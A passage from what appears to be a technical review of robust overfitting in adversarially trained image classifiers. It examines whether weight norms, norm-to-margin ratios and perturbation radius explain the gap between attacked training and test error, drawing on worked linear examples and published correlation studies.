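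Preventing the rise doesn't close the gap, however. Xiao and colleagues (2026) note that methods from 2020 and 2021 reduced the overfitting, but accuracy was still about 80% on attacked training images and 60% on attacked test images.

### What the norm explanation predicts

Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that norms could contribute to robust overfitting. Networks with small norms may be unable to fit the attacked training images, so training moves towards larger norms, and the resulting networks generalize poorly. Checking this hypothesis would take large-scale experiments.

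If they are right, the ratio should climb as the gap opens, and the best checkpoint should have a lower ratio than the last one. On CIFAR-10 the climb should start soon after epoch 100. On SVHN it should start before the first drop in step size, because attacked test error began to rise by then, and after only nine epochs under ℓ2 attacks. Rice and colleagues also used a smaller initial step size, 0.01, on SVHN. A ratio that turned upwards at the right time on both datasets would be much better evidence than one that rose steadily throughout training.

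Larger norms alone would not explain why the damage late in training on SVHN and CIFAR-10 appears only under attack. A larger norm product loosens the bound for clean images as well as the one for attacked images, yet in five of the eight cases in the table, clean test error fell slightly while attacked test error rose. This doesn't contradict the bounds, because they limit the gap between training and test error, not test error itself, and clean training error may have fallen even more.

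### Why raw norms may fall while the gap grows

In networks with batch normalization, the raw norms could well move in the wrong direction. The norm of such a layer settles where the lengthening from gradient steps balances the shrinking from weight decay. Let w be the layer's weight vector, η the step size, λ the weight decay and G the length of the gradient when ‖w‖ = 1. Because the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, a step adds η²G²/‖w‖² to the squared length, while weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The balance is therefore at

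$$\|w\|^4 = \frac{\eta\, G^2}{2\lambda}.$$

If the step size falls tenfold and G stays the same, the balance point falls to 10^(−1/4), or about 56%, of its earlier value. Across 18 such layers, the product of the norms would shrink by a factor of about 30,000. Momentum changes the constant in the formula but not the dependence on η. With a momentum of 0.9 and the other CIFAR-10 settings of Rice and colleagues, weight decay can reduce a layer's norm by about 2% per epoch after the first drop in step size, so 50 epochs are enough for most of this change.

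G may change, but it would have to grow about 3.2-fold to keep the norms the same. In standard training, at least, *Weight Rescaling* (2021) found that weight decay reduced the norms of networks with batch normalization during the middle of training.

The norm explanation depends on the ratio of the norm product to the margin, measured after folding batch normalization into the weights. A fall in the raw norm product would not refute the explanation, because batch normalization cancels the change. Late in training, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, which usually means that their margins grow. If the norm of each of 18 folded layers grows by 10% and the margin grows eightfold, the norm product becomes 5.6 times as large, but the ratio still falls by 30%.

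### The margin at the best checkpoint

Another difficulty in comparing the best checkpoint to the last one is that the margin can be negative. Xiao and colleagues use the fifth percentile of the attacked training margins, which is positive only if the network misclassifies fewer than 5% of the attacked training images. Their VGG networks generally meet this condition at the end of training, but with a weight decay of 6 × 10⁻³ or more, the margin became negative, which made the ratio negative too.

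An early checkpoint is likely to have the same problem. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths, and at every width the best checkpoint had a higher attacked training error than the final network. Stutz and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 still misclassified 10.7% of attacked training images at the end of training. For such a network, the usual ratio is negative at both checkpoints, so the two values can't be compared.

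One solution is to set γ at the margin percentile five points above the training error. If a checkpoint misclassifies 30% of the attacked training images, γ is the 35th percentile of the margins. The bound then limits the gap to five points plus the complexity terms, as it does for a network with no training errors when γ is the fifth percentile.

The corrected ratio could still be higher at the best checkpoint than at the last one, contrary to the prediction. Early checkpoints may have many training images with margins just above zero, which would make γ small and the ratio large.

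### What the published curves show

Rice and colleagues plot errors by epoch but report no norms or margins. Xiao and colleagues plot the gap, the margin, the norm product and the ratio for all four VGG depths. The captions don't name the horizontal axis, but it is most likely the number of training images, because a table beside the CIFAR-100 plots lists results for 10,000 to 50,000 images and the text discusses how large a training set is needed to study trends in the norms. The paper doesn't describe measuring norms at different epochs. If the axis is training-set size, the paper doesn't test whether norms rise when the gap opens during training.

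Xu and Zhang's 200-epoch curves come closer to showing whether norms rise as the gap opens, but their index combines norms with curvature and leaves out the margin. The norms mattered most early in training, which counts against them as the cause of robust overfitting.

*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) is more favourable to the norm explanation, since it attributes the worsening of robust validation results late in training to a classification loss that makes the weight norm hard to reduce.

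When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on clean images, the norm product kept growing after the generalization gap had levelled off, so we would also learn little about the gap under attack from plotting the norm product alone.

None of these studies plots the norm-to-margin ratio of an adversarially trained network by epoch. Measuring it would only require saving the weights during an ordinary run and computing the norms and attacked margins afterwards. Rice and colleagues have published the code for their runs.

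### Late weight updates

The 2023 paper on reweighting offers indirect evidence about what happens to the weights late in training. After epoch 100, its method saves the weights every 400 updates, or about once per epoch, and calculates the change between successive copies. It multiplies each of the last four changes by a number between 0 (discard the change) and 1 (keep all of it), then adds the results to the older weights. The method chooses the multipliers that give the lowest loss on attacked held-out images.

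The average multiplier fell to a very small value after epoch 150 for the ResNet-18, and after epoch 100 for a larger Wide ResNet. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* concludes from this that the method prevents robust overfitting by stopping updates of "unexpected magnitudes". But a multiplier does not measure an update's size, since a value of 0.01 can shrink a large change or a small one. The multipliers also start at zero, which makes small values more likely.

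A control experiment gives clearer evidence that late updates favour the training images. Choosing the multipliers on training images instead of held-out ones lowered the final accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.0% to 41.0%, slightly below the 42.5% from plain adversarial training.

Even so, harmful updates need not make the weights larger. If a layer's weights move from (5, 0) to (3, 4), they travel about 4.5, but their Euclidean norm is 5 before and after. A change like this could take the network to a sharper minimum without changing any layer's norm.

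Evidence from weight averaging is also inconclusive. Averaging may reduce robust overfitting because it shortens weights that point in different directions. For example, (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, but their average, (4, 2), has length about 4.5. Averaging might also work by finding a flatter minimum, and where batch normalization follows the layer, the shorter length has no effect by itself.

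### Separating norms from fit and time

If someone plotted the ratio by epoch and found that it rose with the gap, that would be weak evidence, as with Xu and Zhang's index, because the number of updates and the fit to the attacked training images also rise.

Fit is an especially serious confound because training error is part of the gap. Suppose that between epochs 105 and 200, attacked training error falls from 35% to 10% and attacked test error rises from 45% to 51%. The gap grows by 31 points, from 10 to 41, and 25 of those points come from the fall in training error. If fitting more images requires larger norms, as Xiao and colleagues suggest, the norms will rise with the gap even if they have no effect on test error.

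Comparing the best checkpoint with the last one can't remove this confound, because in the experiments of Rice and colleagues the last one always fits the training images better. It is fairer to compare checkpoints from different runs that have the same training error under the same attack. Any difference between their gaps is then a difference in test error.

Suppose run A reaches an attacked training error of 20% at epoch 110, and run B reaches it at epoch 140 with half the norm-to-margin ratio. If norms drive the gap, A should have the higher test error. If longer training is harmful in itself, B should have the higher test error. If the gap depends only on how well the network fits the training images, their test errors should be about equal.

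Matching runs by epoch would work less well because they can fit the data at different speeds. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that networks with less weight decay train faster but tend to overfit more. One of its experiments lowered the step size early for runs with little weight decay, just before they began to overfit. These runs reached the same clean accuracy as a run with the usual weight decay but were still less robust. Lowering the step size early removes some of the difference in timing, but runs with equal clean accuracy can still differ in their error on attacked training images.

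Suitable runs need not differ in weight decay. Rice and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 design, changing only the step sizes and the epoch at which they first drop, and the runs' lowest test errors under attack ranged from 46.0% to 51.0%. Comparing checkpoints from such runs that fit the training images equally well would show whether the norm-to-margin ratio accounts for any of that five-point range.

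## Whether norms and the gap grow together with the perturbation radius

Adversarial training with a radius of zero is standard training, so the eight VGG pairs compare only two radii, 0 and 8/255, the only radius Xiao and colleagues give for their adversarial training. If larger norms widen the gap, both should also grow with the radius ε between and beyond these values. Since ε changes the bounds by only a few per cent, nearly all of the growth in the bounds would have to come from the norm-to-margin ratio.

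### Why a larger radius may require larger norms

Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that networks with small weight norms lack the capacity to fit the attacked training images. A larger perturbation radius makes the images harder to fit, so the norms should grow with the radius.

For a linear classifier with two classes, we can derive the effect exactly. Let y be the label, +1 or −1, and let w be the weight vector, so that an image is classified correctly when y w·x is positive. If the attacker may move the image by a Euclidean distance of ε, the worst move is directly against w, which gives

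$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|.$$

Suppose some classifier gets every training image right. Among all weight vectors of length 1, choose the one whose smallest clean margin on the training set is largest, and call that margin m. A weight vector of length ‖w‖ in the same direction has a smallest attacked margin of ‖w‖(m − ε). For this to reach 1, the length must be

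$$\|w\| = \frac{1}{m-\varepsilon}.$$

With m = 0.05, the norm is 20 at ε = 0, 50 at ε = 0.03 and 500 at ε = 0.048. It goes to infinity as ε approaches m, and when ε exceeds m, no linear classifier can fit all the attacked images.

This growth is only a rescaling, so it is not strong evidence for the norm explanation. The best direction is the same at every radius below m. The classifiers for ε = 0 and ε = 0.03 therefore differ only in length and predict the same class for every image, so their gaps are equal under any given attack. Their norm-to-margin ratios are also equal if we measure both margins under the same attack. At an attack radius of 0.03, the first has a norm of 20 and a margin of 0.4, and the second has a norm of 50 and a margin of 1, so both ratios are 50.

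Gradient descent also finds this direction. Li, Fang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that adversarial training of a linear classifier with a Euclidean attack converges in direction to the classifier with the largest clean margin. Standard training converges to the same direction, but more slowly. The result holds when the radius is small enough that a linear classifier can still separate the data under attack.

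### Attacks on every pixel

Training against the ℓ∞ attacks in the VGG experiments can change the direction of the weights as well as their length. These attacks reduce the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a weight is useful only if its pixel carries more signal than the attacker can remove.

Suppose each image is its label times a fixed pattern whose value is 0.1 in one pixel and 0.02 in each of 100 others. For each perturbation radius, we can find the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean norm that achieves a margin of 1 under attack.

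| Radius ε | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.03 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

At ε = 0, the classifier uses all 101 pixels. From ε = 0.02 on, the attacker can erase the signal in the 100 weak pixels, so their weights drop to zero and the strong pixel must supply the whole margin. The Euclidean norm, which is also the Frobenius norm of this single layer, more than triples from the first row to the last. The sum of absolute weights, which is the (1,∞) norm, falls by two thirds. Whether norms grow with the radius can therefore depend on which norm is measured, even in one layer.

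Deep networks have no such simple formula, but part of the argument still applies. A network whose margins under attack are all at least 1 at a radius of 8/255 also has margins of at least 1 at 4/255, because every perturbation allowed at the smaller radius is also allowed at the larger one. The smallest norm product that achieves this margin therefore cannot fall as ε grows.

This holds for any of the norms, but only for the smallest norm product that would be enough. Training may stop at weights with a much larger product, and the argument does not imply that this larger product grows with ε.

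### The attack as a penalty on the weights

The same term, ε‖w‖, can also push the norm down. The clearest case is linear regression where the loss is the absolute difference between the prediction and the correct value. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on how much an attack can raise a family of regression losses. For the absolute loss the two bounds are equal, and the attack raises the loss on every example by exactly ε times a norm of the weights, which is the Euclidean norm for Euclidean attacks. Adversarial training is then ordinary training plus a penalty on that norm. A larger radius strengthens the penalty, so the norm of the best weights either shrinks or stays the same.

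Classification differs because a larger weight norm also raises the clean margin. Scaling up the weights lowers the loss on an attacked image if its clean margin per unit of norm is above ε, and raises it if that ratio is below ε. A larger norm therefore helps on every image if the classifier can fit them all under attack. Otherwise, shrinking the weights lowers the loss on the images it gets wrong, and this effect strengthens as the radius grows.

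For example, suppose a classifier has a single weight, and the label (±1) times the input is 0.1 for 80% of the training images and −0.1 for the other 20%, perhaps because their labels are wrong. Under the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the best weight is 13.9 at ε = 0, 10.9 at ε = 0.02 and 6.1 at ε = 0.04. It is zero at ε = 0.06 and above, so the classifier gives every image the same score, much as the small networks of Mądry and colleagues ended up predicting one class for every image.

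The VGG networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 fit nearly all training images attacked at 8/255, so they are closer to the first case, in which a larger radius requires larger norms. The plain ResNet-18 of Stutz and colleagues fit fewer of them and may lie between the two cases. At a large enough radius, any network would stop fitting the images, and the penalty could then have the larger effect.

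The norms might therefore rise and then fall as the radius grows. The gap could do the same, because it cannot stay large once the network stops fitting its attacked training images. Even if the two rose and fell together, this would be weak evidence for the norm explanation, because the network's ability to fit those images could cause both patterns.

### When training stops early

Even when a linear classifier can fit every attacked image, a larger radius does not necessarily produce a larger norm in practice. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weight norm, and its final value depends on how long training lasts.

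A simpler loss, e^(−margin), makes the calculation easy. Suppose every training image has the best clean margin per unit of norm, m, and the weights start at zero. If t is the number of steps times a small step size, then

$$\|w\| \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(1+(m-\varepsilon)^2\,t\big)}{m-\varepsilon}.$$

With m = 0.05 and t = 1,000, the norm is 25 for ε = 0 and 17 for ε = 0.03. At t = 100,000, the order is reversed, with norms of 110 and 186. Early in training, the attack mainly weakens the gradient, so the weights grow more slowly. Later, the loss at the larger radius is still high enough to keep the weights growing, while growth at the smaller radius has nearly stopped.

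Weight decay has a similar effect. If we add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared norm, with λ = 0.001, the best norm is 19 for ε = 0 and 15 for ε = 0.03. With λ = 0.00001, the best norms are 82 and 135. Finding smaller norms at larger radii would therefore not refute the capacity hypothesis by itself, because the runs might have been too short, or the weight decay too strong, for the larger norms to appear.

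### What the penalty acts on in a deep network

In *Adversarial Training Is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020) studied adversarial training with a loss on the distance between a network's scores for the clean and attacked images. They proved that this is equivalent to penalizing an operator norm of the network at the training images, which is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small change to such an image. In a deep network, the penalty therefore need not fall on the weight norms.

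The equivalence is exact only where the network is linear throughout the perturbation radius. A ReLU network is linear there if no ReLU switches between zero and positive output, but a switch becomes more likely as the radius grows. The usual classification loss also differs from the loss in the proof, which does not compare the scores with the correct label.

Because one layer can undo the stretching of another, a larger radius could reduce the stretch near the training images and still increase the norm product. That would also fit Liang and Huang's finding that adversarial training did not reduce layer norms. In their survey of earlier work, Xiao and colleagues distinguish methods that directly penalize how strongly the outputs change with the input from methods that penalize the weights.

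### The radius used for testing

Most studies test a network at the radius ε used to train it. The robust gap can then grow with ε even if the weights do not change, because the attack on the test images also gets stronger.

For a linear classifier, an attack lowers the score of every training and test image by the same amount. Chu therefore argues that the attack only shifts the losses "without inflating its complexity". Complexity here is a new measure that Chu introduces, based on how much a loss can change when its input moves. Chu's bound on the added Rademacher complexity, however, grows with the attack radius ε. For Euclidean attacks, the bound is ε times the largest allowed weight norm, divided by √n.

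But an equal shift can open a large gap in error if training images start with much larger margins than test images. This happens in the earlier example based on the model of Schmidt and colleagues, where a classifier learned from one noisy image with 10,000 pixel values. If we keep its weights fixed and vary only the attack, we get approximately the following:

| Attack radius ε | Attacked training error | Attacked test error | Sum of absolute weights / attacked training margin |
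|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.157 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 1% | 0.159 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 23% | 0.162 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 81% | 0.164 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 99% | 0.167 |

The robust gap rises from 0 to 99 points even though the weights do not change, while the norm-to-margin ratio rises by only about 6%. If a separate classifier were trained for each radius and its norm also happened to grow, a plot of gap against norm could show a near-perfect correlation even though the attack alone produced the gap.

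To separate the two effects, researchers can train networks at several radii, then test them all and measure their margins under the same attack at one common radius. In theory, the training radius affects neither the ratio nor the gap for linear classifiers under Euclidean attacks, provided every radius is below m and training has converged in direction. Any effect in deep networks must come from changes in what they compute, since rescaling cancels out of the ratio.

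### Measurements at several radii

In an experiment described in the January 2026 version of the paper, Chu trained linear classifiers and convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images at six perturbation radii ε, from 0 to 0.10 in steps of 0.02, with ten runs for each. Both training and testing used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss.

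The classification experiments are meant to test Chu's theory of how much an attack adds to Rademacher complexity. In the plots, the gap is often concave in ε, so each step in radius adds less than the previous one. Chu shows the gaps only in figures and reports no weight norms, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether norms and the gap grow together.

The shape of the curve still gives some evidence about the norms. If the norms of a linear classifier stayed the same, the added complexity in Chu's bound would be proportional to ε, so raising ε from 0.01 to 0.04 would make it four times as large. If the norm instead grew as 1/(m − ε), with m = 0.05, the added complexity would be proportional to ε/(m − ε), and the same increase in ε would make it 16 times as large. The curve would then bend upwards, but Chu's curves often bend downwards. If the gap followed this bound, a downward bend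 would suggest that the norms grow little with the radius, or even shrink.

However, the gap may not follow the bound. A gap in error cannot exceed 100 points, so it must eventually level off. Chu's theory also allows a network's response to level off. A sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, whereas a ReLU's output has no upper limit. An attacker who can move a sigmoid's input by at most 1 can move its output by up to 0.24. Raising the input limit to 4 lets the output move by up to 0.76, which is only about three times as far.

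The attack could also affect the shape of the curve. FGSM follows the gradient at the clean image, which works well for a linear classifier. A convolutional network's gradient can change within the radius, so one step may miss part of the worst-case loss, and probably misses more at larger radii. The measured error at large ε would then be too low on both training and test images. Repeating the tests with PGD would show how much of the curve's shape is due to the attack.

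The range of radii is also narrow, since the largest, 0.10, is a third of the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. If norms grow sharply only when the network can barely fit the attacked images, as in the linear formula, the growth might begin beyond 0.10. With only 1,000 training images, the networks may also fit attacks that they could not fit with the full 60,000.

Chu bounds the added complexity by ε times the norm product for deep networks whose activation functions, like the ReLU, never increase distances. The bound has no separate factor for width or depth, but it also lacks the 1/√n factor that makes other bounds shrink with more data. Like the other norm-based bounds, it is far too large to be informative for networks such as the VGGs. Doubling ε doubles the bound if the norm product stays the same, so any faster growth has to come from the weights.

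Sridhar and colleagues' kernel measurements, at radii up to 12/255, come closer to recording norms, but they indicate weight size only roughly. Combining them with Chu's gaps still could not show whether norms and the gap grow together, because the two experiments use different datasets, networks and attacks.

Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could train the same VGG at, say, 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, fold any batch normalization into the weights, and test every network at 4/255. They should compare checkpoints with the same attacked training error at 4/255, since a network trained only against weaker attacks may fit the images less well at that radius. If the norm explanation is right, networks with larger norm-to-margin ratios should have higher attacked test errors, whatever their training radius.

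## Whether the link holds across architectures, datasets and training-set sizes

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues compared many measures proposed to explain the robust gap, including norm products. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, then repeated the analysis on more than 100 networks that other groups had published.

### 1,344 networks at one radius

Eight settings varied:

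- the architecture (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10 or WideResNet-34-10)
- the training method: standard training, plain adversarial training, TRADES, which also penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, or MART, which treats misclassified images differently
- the number of attack steps during training (1 or 10)
- the optimizer, with or without adversarial weight perturbation
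- the batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256)
- random cropping and flipping of the images
- extra training images
- early stopping

The total fits a complete grid of 1,152 adversarially trained networks plus 192 standard-trained ones, for which the number of attack steps doesn't apply. About one network in seven is not adversarially trained. Kim and colleagues always used a perturbation radius of 8/255 and attacked training and test images with 10 steps of PGD. The robust generalization gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points.

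Kim and colleagues used Kendall's τ, as Jiang and colleagues did for clean images. It is positive if networks with a larger value of a measure tend to have larger gaps. They computed it over all pairs of networks and also averaged it over groups of networks that differ in only one setting. In a separate analysis, they replaced the gap with accuracy on attacked test images.

| Setting that varies | Product of Frobenius norms and gap | Product of Frobenius norms and attacked test accuracy | Product of spectral norms and gap |
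|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| Training method | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Attack steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Optimizer | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Batch size | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Cropping and flipping | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Extra images | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Early stopping | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| All pairs of networks | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.13 |

The results in the Frobenius column support the norm explanation more strongly than the results on clean images did. When any setting other than architecture varies, the network with the larger Frobenius product usually has the larger robust generalization gap. The spectral product is only weakly related to the gap.

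The results behind these averages vary a lot between groups, and Kim and colleagues warn that no measure estimates the gap perfectly. Some of the variation is unavoidable because a group whose networks differ only in the number of attack steps contains two networks, so its τ can only be 1 or −1.

The third column shows that networks with larger norm products also tend to be more accurate on attacked test images, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that large norms do harm. A network can have a larger gap and a higher test accuracy only if it fits the attacked training images much better. This agrees with the hypothesis of Xiao and colleagues that fitting attacked images takes larger norms, but it does not suggest that larger norms raise the test error.

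### The norm product within one architecture

The link between the norm product and the robust generalization gap fails across architectures because the product depends so strongly on the architecture. Kim and colleagues give the logarithm of the product of squared Frobenius norms as roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for WideResNet-28-10. If these are natural logarithms, the norm products run from about 10¹¹ to 10²² for ResNet-18 and from 10³⁰ to 10⁴³ for WideResNet-28-10. Every WideResNet-28-10 in these ranges has a larger product than every ResNet-18, regardless of their gaps.

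When Kim and colleagues compared only networks of the same architecture, Kendall's τ between the Frobenius product and the robust generalization gap rose from 0.18 to 0.37, so the network with the larger product also had the larger gap in about 68% of pairs. For the spectral product, τ was 0.03.

The standard-trained networks could be producing this correlation. They fail on attacked training and test images alike, so their robust generalization gaps are near zero. Each architecture has 64 standard-trained networks and 384 adversarially trained ones, so about a quarter of all pairs mix the two. If the standard-trained network had the smaller norm product in every mixed pair, these pairs alone would contribute about 0.25 to τ.

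The correlation between weight norms and the robust generalization gap gets stronger when standard-trained networks are excluded. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis using only networks whose average loss on attacked training images was at most 1.5, a limit that standard-trained networks should far exceed. Within one architecture, τ was then 0.47 for the Frobenius product and 0.19 for the spectral product. This is the best evidence so far that norms and the robust gap are linked among adversarially trained networks.

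How well the networks fit their training images is still a confound. Among the same networks, the attacked training loss has a τ of −0.77 with the gap, so in about 88% of pairs, the network with the lower loss has the larger gap. To control for this, Kim and colleagues grouped networks whose attacked training losses differ by at most 0.1. Within these groups, the Frobenius product had a τ of 0.11.

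That figure is probably too low, because these groups again mix architectures. At similar training loss, networks with more parameters tended to have smaller gaps (τ = −0.23). They also have larger norm products, so comparing across architectures lowers the coefficient. Testing the norm explanation requires comparing networks with the same architecture and similar training loss. Kim and colleagues don't report this comparison, but anyone could run it with the code and trained networks they have released.

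They also don't report the norm-to-margin ratio. The norm product can't simply be divided by their margins, because they compute those margins after squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1, and such a margin doesn't grow in proportion to the weights. The omission may not matter much for networks with positive attacked margins. A tenfold difference in margin would change the natural logarithm of the squared ratio by only 4.6, while the logarithms of the ResNet-18s' squared norm products span about 50.

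Batch normalization is a bigger worry because it allows the weights to be rescaled without changing the predictions. ResNets normally use it, and the definitions in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* don't mention folding it into the weights. A span of 50 means that the largest ResNet-18 norms are about four times the smallest in every layer, and some of that difference may come from such rescaling. For example, batch size affects how noisy the gradients are, and noisier gradients increase the weight norms.

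### How the other measures compare

The next table gives τ with the gap for each measure of weight norm, margin, smoothness and flatness that Kim and colleagues tested, and for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The middle column again includes only networks whose training loss under attack was at most 1.5.

| Measure | Same architecture | Same architecture, loss at most 1.5 | Similar attacked training loss |
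|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Distance from initial weights | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Average loss, clean | −0.24 | −0.63 | 0.03 |
| Average loss, attacked | −0.78 | −0.77 | −0.12 |
| Average margin, clean | 0.24 | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| Average margin, attacked | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
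| 1/γ², clean | 0.07 | −0.48 | −0.09 |
| 1/γ², attacked | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.51 | 0.06 |
| Difference between clean and attacked outputs | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Rise in attacked loss under random weight noise | −0.36 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| Rise in loss under the worst weight change, clean | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
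| Rise in loss under the worst weight change, attacked | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The same relative to weight size, clean | 0.04 | −0.28 | −0.13 |
| The same relative to weight size, attacked | −0.24 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1/(weight noise tolerated), clean | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| 1/(weight noise tolerated), attacked | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| Size of input gradient, clean | −0.42 | −0.64 | −0.35 |
| Size of input gradient, attacked | −0.34 | −0.20 | −0.12 |

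A larger margin on attacked training images goes with a larger gap, although the bounds shrink as the margin grows. The likely reason is that networks with large attacked margins also have low attacked training error, since the correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.13 among networks with similar losses. The rows for 1/γ² don't test the margin in the bounds well either, because γ is the tenth percentile of the margins and is negative whenever a network misclassifies more than 10% of the images. Squaring hides the sign, so margins of 0.5 and −0.5 get the same value.

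Boundary thickness extends the idea of a margin by measuring how far one can move from an image towards an adversarial version of it while the network stays undecided between the two classes. It had looked useful in earlier work that considered only plain adversarial training. Kim and colleagues found that it tracks the gap well in that setting, but not across all the training methods.

The two smoothness measures describe how much a network's outputs change under attack. Networks that are smoother by the first measure have larger gaps, even though TRADES trains networks to be smooth in this sense. The second measure, the local Lipschitz constant, is the largest change in the outputs relative to the change in the image. It has almost no correlation with the gap when the loss is at most 1.5.

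The flatness explanation gets little support. Stutz and colleagues proposed measuring flatness by how much the attacked loss rises under random weight noise. By this measure, sharper minima go with smaller gaps (−0.36), the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Sharper minima also go with lower accuracy on attacked test images (−0.42), so the measure may still help predict test performance. The one strongly positive flatness coefficient (0.59) comes from a measure that, according to Kim and colleagues, mostly separates robust networks from non-robust ones.

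Among networks with similar training losses, the path norm has the largest positive coefficient, 0.25. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds in an image whose values are all 1, and adds up the outputs. Unlike the norm product, it depends on whether the strong weights of successive layers line up. In the earlier example of two small networks, B's scores could change much more than A's, but A had the larger product of spectral norms (9 against 4). The path norm correctly ranks B higher (16 against 0.18).

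Weight size may have some link to the gap beyond what fit to the training data explains, but the link is stronger for a measure that isn't in the bounds of Xiao and colleagues. A regression by Kim and colleagues also suggests this. It predicted the gap from the attacked training loss plus one other measure, using networks with a loss of at most 1.5. The regression explained 86% of the variation with the least useful added measures, 88% with either norm product, and 91% with the clean input gradient.

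Kim and colleagues recommend the input gradient as a measure because it still correlates with the gap (τ = −0.35) at similar training loss. Networks with a larger gradient, whose loss changes faster with the image, tend to have a smaller gap. If large norms widened the gap by making the network react more strongly to changes in its input, one would expect a positive correlation.

### Networks from other groups

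Kim and colleagues analysed more than 100 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that achieve high accuracy under attack. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and included some transformers and some trained on artificially generated images.

| Dataset | Measure | Same architecture | All networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Product of Frobenius norms | 0.12 ± 0.40 | 0.10 |
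| CIFAR-10 | Path norm | 0.24 ± 0.26 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Product of Frobenius norms | 0.30 ± 0.30 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Path norm | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.09 |

The number after ± is the standard deviation between architectures. On CIFAR-10, the average link within one architecture is weaker than in the grid. On CIFAR-100, it is only slightly weaker for the Frobenius product and stronger for the path norm. The Frobenius product's link varies much more across architectures than in the grid, where its standard deviation was only 0.03. On CIFAR-10, its standard deviation is more than three times its average. RobustBench had too few ImageNet networks to compare within one architecture.

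Kim and colleagues suggest that different activation functions and training data may have changed the norms. The selection of networks also matters, because a collection of highly robust networks leaves out many with poor test accuracy and large gaps. The choice of attack probably isn't the cause. Kim and colleagues also measured the gap with AutoAttack for 30 of the CIFAR-10 networks, and for all but two it increased almost linearly with the PGD gap.

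### Deeper VGG networks

Xiao and colleagues vary the depth more systematically, using VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers. They warn that larger networks have larger norm products anyway, so comparing depths can't show that norms affect the gap.

On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 has a larger product of weight norms than VGG-11 only because it has more layers, even though its typical layer has a smaller norm. A typical VGG-11 product of 10⁹·⁵ means an average norm of about 7.3 per layer, compared with about 5.5 for VGG-19.

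It would be safer to test the prediction separately at each depth than to compare per-layer average norms across depths. Averaging would remove most of the effect of depth, but the bounds contain the product of the layer norms, and replacing it with an average gives up the theoretical reason for looking at norms.

### Dense and sparse weights

Vision transformers differ from VGG more than deeper networks do. They divide the image into patches and use attention layers, which combine information across patches. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 8/255, then attacked the test images in several norms. In the last column below, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

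| Architecture | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD | Accuracy under all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 46.5% | 33.5% |
| CoAtNet (attention and convolution) | 48.3% | 32.2% |
| VGG | 50.9% | 25.3% |
| WideResNet | 55.2% | 20.9% |
| ResNet | 54.2% | 14.3% |
| CvT (transformer) | 41.4% | 8.8% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of PVTv2 and CoAtNet to sparse weights. Most weights in these two networks are very close to zero, while ResNet and its relatives have much denser weights. The argument starts from linear classifiers, for which Yin and colleagues showed that the term an attack adds to the complexity doesn't grow with the number of pixels if the sum of absolute weights is capped. A tight cap favours sparse weights, and Liu and colleagues found CoAtNet's sparsest weights in its attention layers.

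They use "robust generalization" to mean test accuracy under several kinds of attack, most of them different from the attack used in training, rather than the robust gap. Against the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, ResNet beats PVTv2 by almost 8 points. A network that fitted its training images badly could also come first in the last column with hardly any gap.

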